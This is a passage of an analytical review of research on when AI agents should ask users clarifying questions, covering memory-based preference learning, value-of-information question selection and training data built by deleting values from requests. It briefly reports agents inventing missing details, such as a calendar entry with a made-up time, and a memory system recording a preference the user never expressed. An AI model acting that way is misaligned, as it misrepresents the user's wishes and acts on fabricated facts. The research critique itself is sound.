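AppMem works through the history ten screenshots at a time and writes notes for each app. If the user leaves an activity unfinished and returns to it later, AppMem merges the notes. When a request arrives, the model selects the apps likely to matter, reads only their notes, and tries other apps if something is still missing.

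Memory's 13-point lead over asking does not show that it is better in general, because Liu and colleagues put every missing fact in the history and had the user give only rough clues, to imitate someone who has forgotten the details. A user who remembered the repairman's number could have given it when asked. The benchmark also has no requests that depend on details a history could not contain, such as the number of guests coming tomorrow.

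Memory and questions might also work well together. With AppMem, the agent failed 33.1% of the tasks because it hadn't retrieved the information it needed. A hint might have helped it look in the right place, but Liu and colleagues did not test the combination.

### How people want to be asked

Even when a question is necessary, people may want it asked in different ways. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, published in October, tested whether assistants can learn such preferences. (This is not the team behind PersonaCUABench.) Their benchmark, MemPABench, has three settings for missing information:

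- **Infer:** ask nothing and use reasonable, safe defaults.
- **Structured:** ask for everything in one message.
- **Iterative:** ask for one detail at a time.

If a calendar entry lacks a day and a time, the assistant should ask no questions if the user prefers defaults and two if the user prefers questions one at a time, so no single rate of asking suits both users. Question recall would also be misleading for the first user, because an assistant that correctly used defaults would score zero.

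The same person may want different things in different settings. MemPABench has four simulated users with 14 preferences each, including preferences about tone, autonomy and questions. Of these 56 preferences, 18 differ between the user's work and private life. But Li and colleagues derived most of the preferences from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, so the benchmark can't show how common each preference is among real people.

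Each assistant has 99 sessions with each user over four simulated months. The user rarely states a preference outright, but reacts when the assistant gets one wrong. In later tests, the assistant has to choose a setting, and the main score is how often it chooses the one the user wants.

Without memory, four models averaged 49.6%, not far above the 45.2% expected from random choice. A notes file that the assistant read in full raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that searched stored memories for text similar to the user's message stayed at about 50%. They tended to retrieve the topics of earlier sessions and miss how the user had wanted the assistant to behave. In the tests that the researchers examined, these systems gave the assistant a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the notes file.

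These scores cover all 14 preferences. Li and colleagues report accuracy for missing information only in combination with a preference about handling several topics at once. Accuracy on that pair was 34% to 44%, depending on the memory system. Random choice would give about 42%, so there is little sign that the assistants learned how each user wanted to be asked.

Even when the assistants knew the preference, they didn't always follow it. When the researchers told them which setting to use, the assistants almost always selected it. But a language model judged that they followed it well in only 74% of those correct selections for "structured" and 61% for "iterative". The failures were mostly cases where the assistants asked too little and filled in facts themselves. In one test, an assistant selected "iterative" and then created a calendar entry with a made-up time. The simulated user replied,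 "You really should have asked me what time I wanted to arrive."

### When an old preference no longer fits

An assistant that relies on history may also apply a preference the user has dropped. In one iPrefBench task, the user says "Start recording my usual morning workout." The user ran in the mornings for months but has cycled instead for the past month. The agent started recording a run. Agents did worse than usual at matching the user's wishes on tasks with such a change, though there are only ten such tasks.

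MemPABench also includes preferences that change, such as when a user starts to require confirmation after the assistant sends a message too early. With the notes file, assistants chose correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory. Some failures involved preferences the assistant never learned, so not all of them came from following an outdated one.

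The notes file made a different error more common. When users wanted different things at work and in private life, assistants with the file applied a preference from one setting to the other in 26.9% of cases, compared with 6.0% for assistants with no memory.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of error in tool calls. In one example, the memory records that a user skims novels, and the agent chooses a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, irrelevant preferences like this worsened between 38% and 83% of the critical parameter values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to provoke the error, so these figures show that models are susceptible to it but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. When the models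 were free to reply in words, they rarely asked for clarification.

A memory system may store a preference the user never expressed. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject without accepting. The memory system recorded the suggestion as the user's preference, and the agent later cited it as the reason for its choice.

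Dabas and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened values from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% for neutral memories. A separate filter removed every irrelevant memory from their main test. But on 50 harder cases, where the connection between a memory and the task was less obvious, it kept only 61% of the relevant ones. An assistant with this filter would have to guess or ask again for some things the user had already told it.

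## Structured uncertainty: calculating which question is worth asking

Many missing details fall between iPrefBench's two labels, inferable and ask-only. For example, a traveller who took a standard room on nine of the last ten trips will probably want one again. An agent could estimate that probability and use it to calculate whether a question is worth the interruption. *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) develops such a calculation for tool calls.

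### The value of a question

A language model first proposes tool calls that might fit the request and marks the values it can't determine as unknown. The agent then lists the possible values of each unknown parameter, using the schema and current data. Each way of filling in the unknown values gives a candidate call, which has some probability of being the one the user wants.

The lists can make a question unnecessary. In an example from Suri and colleagues, a user wants to "call Alex from work" and has two contacts named Alex. Only one has a work number, so the agent doesn't need to ask which one the user means.

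If the agent has to act at once, its best choice is the likeliest candidate. A question is useful if the answer would, on average, make the best choice more likely to be right. The size of that improvement is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI(q) = E_r[max_c π(c | q, r)] − max_c π(c)

Here q is the question, r is a possible answer, c is a candidate call and π(c) is the probability of that call. The last term is the current chance that the agent's best guess is correct. The term before it is that chance after the agent gets an answer, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by their probability. The information is called "perfect" because the calculation assumes the answer is true and settles whatever the agent asked.

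The agent subtracts a cost from this value:

Cost(q) = λ × (number of earlier questions about the same parameters)

It asks the question with the highest EVPI minus cost. If that score is below α × max π(c), it makes the most likely call instead. It also stops asking when one candidate is probable enough or it reaches a question limit. Suri and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and α to 0.1.

### An example with invented numbers

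Suppose a version of book_hotel offers standard rooms and suites, and the user has given everything except the city and room type. Four cities are equally likely. The user wants a standard room with probability 0.9, whatever the city.

| What the agent learns | Chance that its best guess is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | – |
| The city | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| The room type | 0.25 | 0.025 |
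| Both | 1 | 0.775 |

The agent should ask about the city. Once it knows the city, asking about the room type would raise its chance of being right from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1. The second question is worth asking if the penalty for each question is 0.05, but if the penalty is 0.15, the agent should book a standard room without asking.

A flat penalty per question is a simplification, because the method penalizes only repeated questions. Whether the agent asks about the room therefore depends on the stopping rule. With α at 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the agent asks because the gain is slightly higher.

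The stopping rule is simpler when parameters are independent. Let a be the probability of a parameter's most likely value, and b the probability that the best guesses for all the other parameters are right. Learning the parameter's value raises the chance that every value is right from ab to b, so the agent asks if b − ab ≥ αab, which simplifies to a ≤ 1/(1 + α). If α is 0.1, the agent asks about any parameter whose most likely value has a probability below about 0.91. A larger α lowers this threshold, so the agent asks fewer questions, although Suri and colleagues' appendix describes the opposite effect.

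Because the first question carries no penalty, the scoring also favours broad questions. "Which city, and what type of room?" gains 0.775, more than either question alone, with no added penalty. That suits this traveller, but the same scoring would also favour a first message that asked for ten details.

### SAGE-Agent and ClarifyBench

Suri and colleagues built the method into an agent, SAGE-Agent, and tested it on a new benchmark, ClarifyBench. The benchmark has 716 tasks that involve documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and files. The last four domains come from the Berkeley leaderboard, but in ClarifyBench a language model plays the user and can answer the agent's questions. Some requests are complete, some omit up to three values or state them vaguely, and some would cause an error if the agent followed them literally. The published counts for these three types add up to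 only 652, and Suri and colleagues don't explain the difference.

All the agents in this table used GPT-4o. Success is the share of expected tool calls that the agent made with the right values.

| Agent | Success, ambiguous requests | Questions, ambiguous requests | Questions, complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| ProCOT, prompted to look for ambiguity before acting | 54.3% | 2.07 | 2.14 |
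| Active Task Disambiguation, which compares sampled solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 | 2.94 |
| Basic agent with the schemas spelled out | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

The reduction in questions is large and well supported, but the gain in success is less certain. If the published spreads are standard deviations over tasks, SAGE-Agent's four-point lead over the next best agent is less than twice its standard error.

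SAGE-Agent asks fewer questions than the other agents, but it isn't much better at saving them for the requests that need them. It asked about one question per task when the request was complete, only 0.3 fewer than when it was ambiguous. The penalty for repetition explains only part of why it asks less than the others. In a smaller test, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.5 cut questions on ambiguous requests by 18% and barely changed success. Without the penalty, SAGE-Agent would therefore ask roughly 1.7 questions per ambiguous request, still fewer than any of the other agents.

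Suri and colleagues also used the uncertainty measure to train two Qwen2.5 models on When2Call. They multiplied the reward for choosing the correct type of response by the certainty of the call, or by one minus that certainty if the response was a question. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With the ordinary reward, the larger model reached only 45.1%. Each figure is the best of three runs.

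The measure can't detect guessing, because it gives any value the model has filled in a certainty of 1, even an invented one. The labels in the training data therefore have to penalise calls with invented values. The weighting gives the model a reason to identify what is missing, because to earn a reward for a question, it has to write out the unfinished call and mark a value as unknown. This requirement may explain the improvement, though Suri and colleagues did not test it separately.

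### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation is only as accurate as its probabilities, and SAGE-Agent's are crude. It assigns a probability of 1 to any value the model has filled in, and 1/n to an unknown value with n listed possibilities. The 0.9 for a standard room would become 0.5, even if the user had never booked a suite.

Under the stopping rule above, any unknown parameter with at least two equally likely values is worth asking about, so the calculation mostly determines the order of the questions and prevents repeats. Whether to ask at all depends on an earlier step, in which the language model marks a value as unknown or fills it in. A model that tends to guess can do so at that step, before the agent calculates anything.

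Free text is even harder, because nobody can list every possible guest name or message. Suri and colleagues give each unknown free-text value a probability of 0.0001, so a question about it nearly always scores higher than one about a parameter with a short list of possible values. As written, the formula covers all of a tool's parameters, not just the required ones, so a question about an optional special-requests field could outrank one about the city.

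Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid lists altogether. (This is not the team behind InteractComp.) They consider an exact calculation over open-ended goals intractable, so they train a small model to ask questions that make the user's true goal more probable. The reward is the change in the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the goal, once it has seen the question and answer:

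reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

L is the length of the goal in tokens. The true goal is needed only during training. Training also requires a strict simulated user, because a helpful one reveals the goal in response to vague questions, which rewards the model for asking them.

Deng and colleagues tested their trained 1.7-billion-parameter model on τ-Bench, in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers. The model averaged 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The agent it assisted completed 18.3% of 115 shop tasks, compared with 16.5% without any clarification, and 17.3% of 50 airline tasks, compared with 14.3%, a gain of only about two tasks in each set. When training instead rewarded questions that another language model rated as good, the agent did as well on shop tasks but completed only 8.0% of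 airline tasks, which suggests that a question can look good without being useful.

### Questions that matter together

SAGE-Agent treats parameters as independent, although it can shorten one parameter's list of possible values when the user settles another. But a traveller might take a standard room in Lisbon for work and a suite in Paris for a holiday, so learning the city would change the odds for the room.

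The value of asking about one parameter can depend on whether the agent already knows another, even when the two are independent. In the hotel example, asking about the room gains 0.025 before the agent knows the city and 0.1 afterwards. Suri and colleagues claim that questions have diminishing returns, but their proof is about entropy, a different measure of uncertainty. The hotel example contradicts their claim for EVPI.

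This matters because the method looks only one question ahead. Suppose that two parameters each have four equally likely values and that every question carries a flat penalty of 0.2. One answer would raise the chance of a correct call from 1/16 to 1/4, a gain of 0.1875, which is less than the penalty, so the agent would guess instead of asking. But two answers would raise the chance to 1, a gain of 0.9375 for a total penalty of 0.4. SAGE-Agent's own stopping rule avoids this mistake because its threshold is lower when a guess is less likely to be right.

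### Mistakes of unequal cost

EVPI in this form counts a call as either right or wrong, so booking the wrong room type is as bad as booking the wrong city. Suppose a booking in the right city with the wrong room is worth 0.8 of a perfect one. Once the agent knows the city, booking a standard room has an expected value of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. Asking about the room then gains 0.02 instead of 0.1, and even a penalty of 0.05 for asking would outweigh that gain.

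*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such stakes by weighing a question's expected benefit against the effort it demands of the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Someone still has to specify how bad each mistake would be, which a hotel's schema doesn't include.

The value of asking also depends on what happens after a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for the chance to act again after the user corrects a wrong action. If an action ends the task, the assistant has no such chance, so asking first is worth more.

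### QuestBench: when one fact is enough

Logic and mathematics problems don't require probabilities, because a program can work out exactly which facts would settle the answer. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked one necessary fact and asked them to choose the right question from a list. For example, to calculate how many eggs Janet has after eating one, a model needs to know how many she started with.

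The logic problems involve working out whether an imaginary person has some property, given rules about her other properties. The planning problems involve finding the shortest way to rearrange blocks, and some can be solved without asking a clarifying question. The last row of the table is for an ordinary search algorithm that works through the possibilities up to ten steps deep.

| | Logic | Planning | Maths in equations | Maths in words |
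|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search algorithm | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The models are from 2024, but the comparison with the algorithm is still useful. When the rules are explicit, a program can find the right question almost every time, so an agent could use one to choose what to ask.

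Solving a problem and identifying what information it lacks also turned out to be different skills. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic problems that GPT-4o could solve once given the missing fact, its score for choosing which question to ask stayed at 27.4%. In another test, models could answer "not sure" if a planning problem lacked information. This was the right answer for 41.8% of the problems, but GPT-4o gave it for only 0.7%.

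### When several facts are missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) extended QuestBench to problems that lack up to four facts. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The model asks for one fact at a time and decides when to answer. The main measure is whether the model has gathered enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of whether it then answers correctly.

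These are the results for logic:

| Model | Learned enough, one fact missing | Learned enough, three missing | Right answer, three missing | Kept asking after it knew enough, three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 40.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% |

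Every model answered correctly more often than it had asked enough questions to determine the answer. The answer is always yes or no, and the number of extra correct answers is close to what random guessing would produce. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, stopped asking questions too early in 59.5% of cases. If it guessed right in half of those and answered correctly in all the other cases, its accuracy would be about 70%, close to the actual 67.5%.

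GPT-5 seldom stopped too early, but it usually asked more questions than it needed to, averaging 2.1 even when only one fact was missing. It also didn't have an advantage in every subject. On one kind of gene-network problem with three facts missing, GPT-5 learned enough in 60.0% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95.5%. In logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned enough in only 38.0% of cases.

The models detected that facts were missing but often misjudged how many. Asked how many facts were missing from logic problems, they almost never chose zero. When two were missing, they underestimated more than four times as often as they overestimated. Telling them the true number helped them only a little in choosing the right set. The prompt for the main task stated that the facts were insufficient and that the model must ask, so these results don't show how often models would notice a gap unprompted. Huang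 and colleagues also treat every question as equally burdensome, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Ask2Decide: facts that change the plan

A missing fact may not be worth asking about, even if it affects the outcome. In *From Questions to Decisions* (November 2026), Tang, Fan and colleagues give the example of a factory that blends candy. The current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so asking about it can't improve the decision. The price of maltose does change the recipe, so asking about it can help.

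Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent has incomplete records and can question an operator who knows what has changed today. An optimisation program calculates the value of each hidden fact as its regret:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

An impossible plan has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The regret is therefore the worst loss that the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know the fact. Unlike EVPI, it requires no probabilities, but it also doesn't account for how likely the fact is.

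The regret for a hidden fact depends on what else the agent knows. In one transport task, the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 when considered alone to 0.141 once the agent knows the other hidden facts. The regret for a vehicle's earlier return time falls from 0.353 to 0.007.

Tang and colleagues pair many of the important facts with "twins", which sound just as important but leave the best plan unchanged. For example, requiring vehicle 1 to be back by 10:00 changes the routes, but requiring vehicle 2 to be back by 10:40 does not. An agent that works out what matters should ask about more of the important facts than of their twins.

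| Model | Questions per task | Important facts asked about | Twins asked about | First plans that could not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 39% | 27% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 36% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 36% | 31% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

The models only slightly favoured the facts that mattered. On the 17 large tasks where the program could calculate exact values, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins. Planning ability wasn't the main obstacle, since only 5% to 28% of the models' first plans were unworkable when they had every fact from the start.

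Still, asking about a twin is not always a mistake. The regret usually compares the plan made without the fact to the plan made with its true value, which the agent doesn't know before asking. Vehicle 2's return at 10:40 doesn't change the plan, but a return at 9:00 might have, so the question could have been reasonable. A fairer test would consider all the return times the agent had reason to think possible. The agents could have tried these times in their own optimisation program before choosing a question. Tang and colleagues suggest building an agent that ranks its questions by regret, but they did not test one.

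They also had 19 people play the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact the agent needed, compared with 7% from an ordinary simulated operator. An agent that acts first and expects the user to supply the missing detail may learn only that the plan is wrong.

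## AskToAct and DiaFORGE: training on requests with values removed

An agent that calculates which question to ask still needs a language model to detect missing values, and training can improve that step directly. When2Call's training examples taught models to choose a single reply, and HiL-Bench's reward encouraged useful questions. Developers can also train a model to imitate whole conversations in which an assistant asks, gets an answer and makes the right call. Writing these conversations by hand is slow, and *TOUMAII* (2026) describes preference data for tool calls in realistic multi-turn conversations as extremely scarce.

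*ASKTOACT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) generates the conversations from public collections that pair complete requests with correct tool calls. (A different team wrote *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*.) When a program deletes a value from a request, the value remains in the call, so the program can use it to determine what the assistant should ask and what the user should answer.

### From a finished call to a conversation

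One example starts with a request for fried chicken from Uber Eats and a Lyft ride to the delivery address.

| Tool | Parameter | Value in the correct call | In the shortened request |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_food_delivery | food | fried chicken | "some food" |
| order_food_delivery | platform | Uber Eats | unchanged |
| order_food_delivery | location | 123 Main St. | unchanged |
| order_taxi | platform | Lyft | deleted |
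| order_taxi | location | 123 Main St. | unchanged |

The conversation takes shape in five steps:

1. A program picks values to remove at random, here the food and the ride company. It leaves some requests complete, so the model also sees cases where it shouldn't ask.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the request, either deleting each chosen value or replacing it with something vaguer. A filter discards the result if the replacement means almost the same as the original.
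3. GPT-4o splits the task into one step per call and writes a question for each removed value.
4. Templates assemble the conversation. The assistant lists what it knows and what it lacks, then asks about the food. The user answers "fried chicken" in a tone that may be friendly, neutral, dismissive or irritated. The assistant confirms this and asks about the ride company.
5. Once it has every value, the assistant writes the original calls.

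This produced 35,261 requests, of which 29,821 were for training. Three graduate students checked a sample of 400 and accepted 96% on average.

### Inserting mistakes and correcting them

Zhang and colleagues inserted mistakes, each followed by an apology and the right behaviour, into some of the training conversations so that the model would see how to recover from a bad question.

| Mistake | Example | Correction |
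|---|---|---|
| Asking for a stated detail | Where to drop the user off | Notes that the user gave the address, then asks about the ride company |
| Asking too vaguely | Whether the user wants anything particular in hospital names | Asks which name to search for |
| Asking something irrelevant | Whether to show a ZIP code in bold | Asks for a year that another tool needs |
| Repeating a question | How many events to list, for the second time | Notes the earlier answer, then asks for a city |
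| Stopping too early | A call with a placeholder for a TikTok user's ID | Admits that information is missing and asks for the ID |

Imitating these conversations in full would also teach the mistakes. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is high when the model finds the target text improbable. Zhang and colleagues put markers around each mistaken passage and leave that passage out of the sum:

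loss = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens), over the target tokens outside the marked passages

The mistake stays in the model's input, so the model learns to write the correction after it, but training does not make the mistake itself more likely.

When the assistant asks a vague or irrelevant question, the user replies that they can't help before the assistant corrects itself. The other three corrections come in the same message as the mistake, so a person would see the assistant ask where to drop them off and immediately take the question back. A model that ends its message after the question never produces the correction.

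### What the trained model learned

Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and one by adjusting all the weights. About 30% of the training conversations contained a mistake and its correction. In the test, a larger Qwen model simulated users of six personality types, and every model's prompt included an instruction not to guess.

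In this table, "recovered" is the share of missing values the model obtained by asking, which is close to question recall. "Per round" is the number of values recovered per round of questions, as a percentage. Call accuracy combines precision and recall over every tool, parameter and value. The unseen tools come from TaskBench, a different collection.

| Model | Recovered | Per round | Call accuracy | Recovered, unseen tools | Per round, unseen tools | Call accuracy, unseen tools |
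|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 55.5% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 64.8% | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| AskToAct, LoRA | 57.7% | 63.4% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 53.5% | 64.8% |
| AskToAct, all weights | 63.9% | 68.1% | 73.1% | 69.9% | 57.3% | 69.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.6% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 38.1% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 74.5% | 67.7% | 72.4% | 53.4% | 69.6% |

The method recovers more than 57% of missing values, a result the abstract highlights, but the untrained model already recovered 55.5%. Call accuracy improved much more. Part of that gain probably came from learning this collection's conventions for writing calls, since the scoring requires exact matches. On unseen tools, the fully trained model gained 7.6 points instead of 15.6, and its lead over GPT-4o disappeared.

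The improvement per round is better evidence that the model learned to ask good questions, because it was larger on unseen tools than on familiar ones. However, the same process removed values from the requests in both cases.

The comparison with specialised tool-calling models is less informative. xLAM-7B, which was trained on the same collection without clarification, recovered 0.3% of the missing values. But it scored only 11% for choosing the right tools, which suggests that it couldn't handle the test's format.

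The inserted mistakes had a small effect. After LoRA training without them, the model recovered 53.9% of missing values, slightly less than it did before training. Its call accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 68.7% when the mistakes were included. When half the conversations contained a mistake, call accuracy fell to 63.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 requests for each kind of mistake. After training with the inserted mistakes, repeated questions fell from 9.1% to 6.8% of turns, as did questions about stated details, but only because the model asked more questions. The percentages match 7 of 77 turns before and 7 of 103 after, so the number of each error didn't change. By the same calculation, vague questions rose from 5 to 12 and irrelevant ones from 5 to 9. The number of requests with an unresolved gap fell from 19 to 16, which could be chance. Correction training seems to have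 made the model ask more questions without making it better at avoiding bad ones.

### DiaFORGE: tools that are nearly the same

Business software adds another difficulty, because a company may have several tools that do almost the same thing. *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky* (Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber, 2025) describes a new manager who wants to approve the team's outstanding training requests. One tool approves internal training, another approves external training, and a third approves both. The manager means internal training only, since external courses come out of the team's budget. A model that checks only for empty required parameters would not notice that the type of training is unspecified.

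Their method, DiaFORGE, starts with a tool and a set of correct values. Instead of deleting values from a written request, it tells a simulated user to hold them back. The conversation has two stages:

1. The user describes the goal vaguely, and the assistant asks questions until it can tell the right tool from similar ones.
2. The assistant asks for the values that the tool requires, and the user supplies the ones it asks for.

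Software then checks the format, the tool and the values, and language models judge whether the conversation makes sense. DiaFORGE discards any conversation that fails a check. Hathidara and colleagues released about 5,000 business tool descriptions with conversations built on them, and trained open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to imitate the assistant's replies.

In the live test, the trained model converses with a user played by GPT-4o and succeeds if its first call uses the right tool and all the right values. For each user turn, GPT-4o writes three candidate replies, and other copies of GPT-4o vote on which one to use. Experts read every conversation and removed those in which the simulated user made something up, which were fewer than 1%.

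| Model | Correct call | Called the right tool | Made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before → after training | 21% → 89% | 21% → 94% | 79% → 3% |
| Nemotron 49B, before → after training | 72% → 89% | 87% → 92% | 8% → 3% |
| GPT-4o, calls written as text | 62% | 63% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, built-in tool calling | 56% | 87% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, calls written as text | 39% | 43% | 55% |
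| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, built-in tool calling | 40% | 82% | 3% |

In the version published in July 2026, Hathidara and colleagues report gains of 27 points over GPT-4o and 49 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both comparison models date from 2024, so the gains are weak evidence of an advantage over current models. The gains are too large to be due to chance, even though the published rates imply only 119 test conversations.

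Much of the improvement came from finishing conversations with a tool call. Gemma had rarely called the wrong tool, but in 79% of conversations it never called one. With built-in tool calling, the usual problem was an incorrect call. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, chose the right tool in 77% of conversations but got the whole call right in only 30%. It had filled in the expected parameters, so the difference probably comes from wrong values, many of them presumably guesses.

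Hathidara and colleagues also ran a version with fixed user messages. GPT-4o, writing its calls as text, succeeded in 19% of those conversations, compared with 62% when the user could respond. As with the Berkeley leaderboard, fixed user messages make a model that asks questions look worse than it is.

Without practice on similar tools, Gemma's success rate fell from 89% to 63%, and its rate of wrong tool calls rose from 3% to 18%. Leaving the flawed conversations in the training data lowered the success rate more, to 56%.

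Gemma's overall score on the Berkeley leaderboard barely changed after DiaFORGE training, from 59.3% to 59.2%, whereas fine-tuning on When2Call had lowered scores on ordinary calls. This suggests that the training didn't make the model too cautious to act. The model could still ask needless questions, which the live test doesn't count. Every test conversation also has a suitable tool, so a model never needs to decline.

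### Simulated conversations without real tools

Training conversations often need tool results as well as questions and answers. Running real business tools to get them can be expensive or expose private data. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, make up the results.

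Their method, DiGiT-TC, also works backwards from the calls. The model first writes a series of linked calls, such as one that looks up a film's showtimes and another that books the first showing. It then writes a request that mentions only the booking, so the assistant has to work out the lookup. Next, the model gets only the request and has to write the calls again. DiGiT-TC keeps the example if the new calls include all the details in the original ones.

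The model writes the clarification examples in a separate step, producing a request that is too general and a question to clarify it. In one example, the user wants the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan, then calls the tool with the answers, $8,000 and 60 months.

Crouse and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 examples and tested them on the Berkeley leaderboard:

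| Model | Missing-parameter score, before → after | Base version, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% → 30.5% | 12.0% → 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0% → 24.0% | 13.5% → 37.0% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 19.0% → 16.5% | 28.5% → 39.5% |

All three improved more on the base version, where nothing is missing, so these results are poor evidence that the models learned to ask. Models also get no credit for asking a question on the Berkeley test.

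The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, don't settle the matter either. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 examples, Crouse and colleagues removed the clarification examples together with those about failed tool calls. The missing-parameter score fell from 22% to 19%, while the base score fell from 41% to 35%. If the clarification examples had mainly taught the model to handle missing values, the missing-parameter score would probably have fallen more than the base score. Removing the two kinds of examples separately and counting the model's questions would be a better test.

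### Cleaner gaps than people leave

When a value is removed from a request, the missing information has one correct answer, which the user knows and can give in the form the tool expects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing values may not match how people naturally leave things out. In the paper's opening example, someone looking for the nearest McDonald's has to supply their latitude and longitude. The paper presents this exchange as a success, but few people know their coordinates, and a phone could look them up. The method doesn't cover values the model has to infer from earlier tool results, so it can't teach a model when to look something up instead of asking.

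Removing values can also teach a model to ask unnecessary questions. In one training conversation, the user wants details of "some" technology events, and the assistant asks for the maximum number to retrieve. The tool's default of five would probably have been fine. But the program had removed the number 10 from the original request, so the question counts as necessary in the training data.

Conversations made this way can also be less coherent than real ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues observe in *ToolFlow* that methods for generating tool conversations often don't account for how one turn relates to the next. DiGiT-TC makes its longer examples by joining up to ten conversations at random, so a model gets little practice using details from much earlier in the same conversation.

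Tests built by the same process may hide these weaknesses. An earlier version of AskToAct, with a weaker base model and about a tenth of the data, had a call accuracy of 73% on familiar kinds of tools and 53% on unseen ones. GPT-4o, which had no such training, fell less, from 77% to 66%. The published version of AskToAct also had a smaller drop, but Zhang and colleagues had changed both the model and the data, so it is unclear which change helped.

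DiaFORGE's test differs more from its training data. The tools come from different parts of the business, and the simulated user gives short commands instead of the long, vague messages used in training. Hathidara and colleagues chose this style to resemble their company's real users. In about 76% of the test conversations, the model has to ask for a missing required value, a share they say reflects real use. The trained models still succeed, which is good evidence that they learned more than the wording of the training conversations, although the simulated user still knows every answer.

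The only test with people's own requests is very small. Zhang and colleagues had three participants write ten incomplete requests each and continue each conversation until they were satisfied. The fully trained model completed 29 of the 30 tasks and recovered 35 of the 41 missing details, while the untrained model completed 26 and recovered 27. The trained model also averaged fewer rounds of questions, 2.6 instead of 3.2. These results are encouraging, but the participants had been told to leave something out, so they knew what the model ought to ask.
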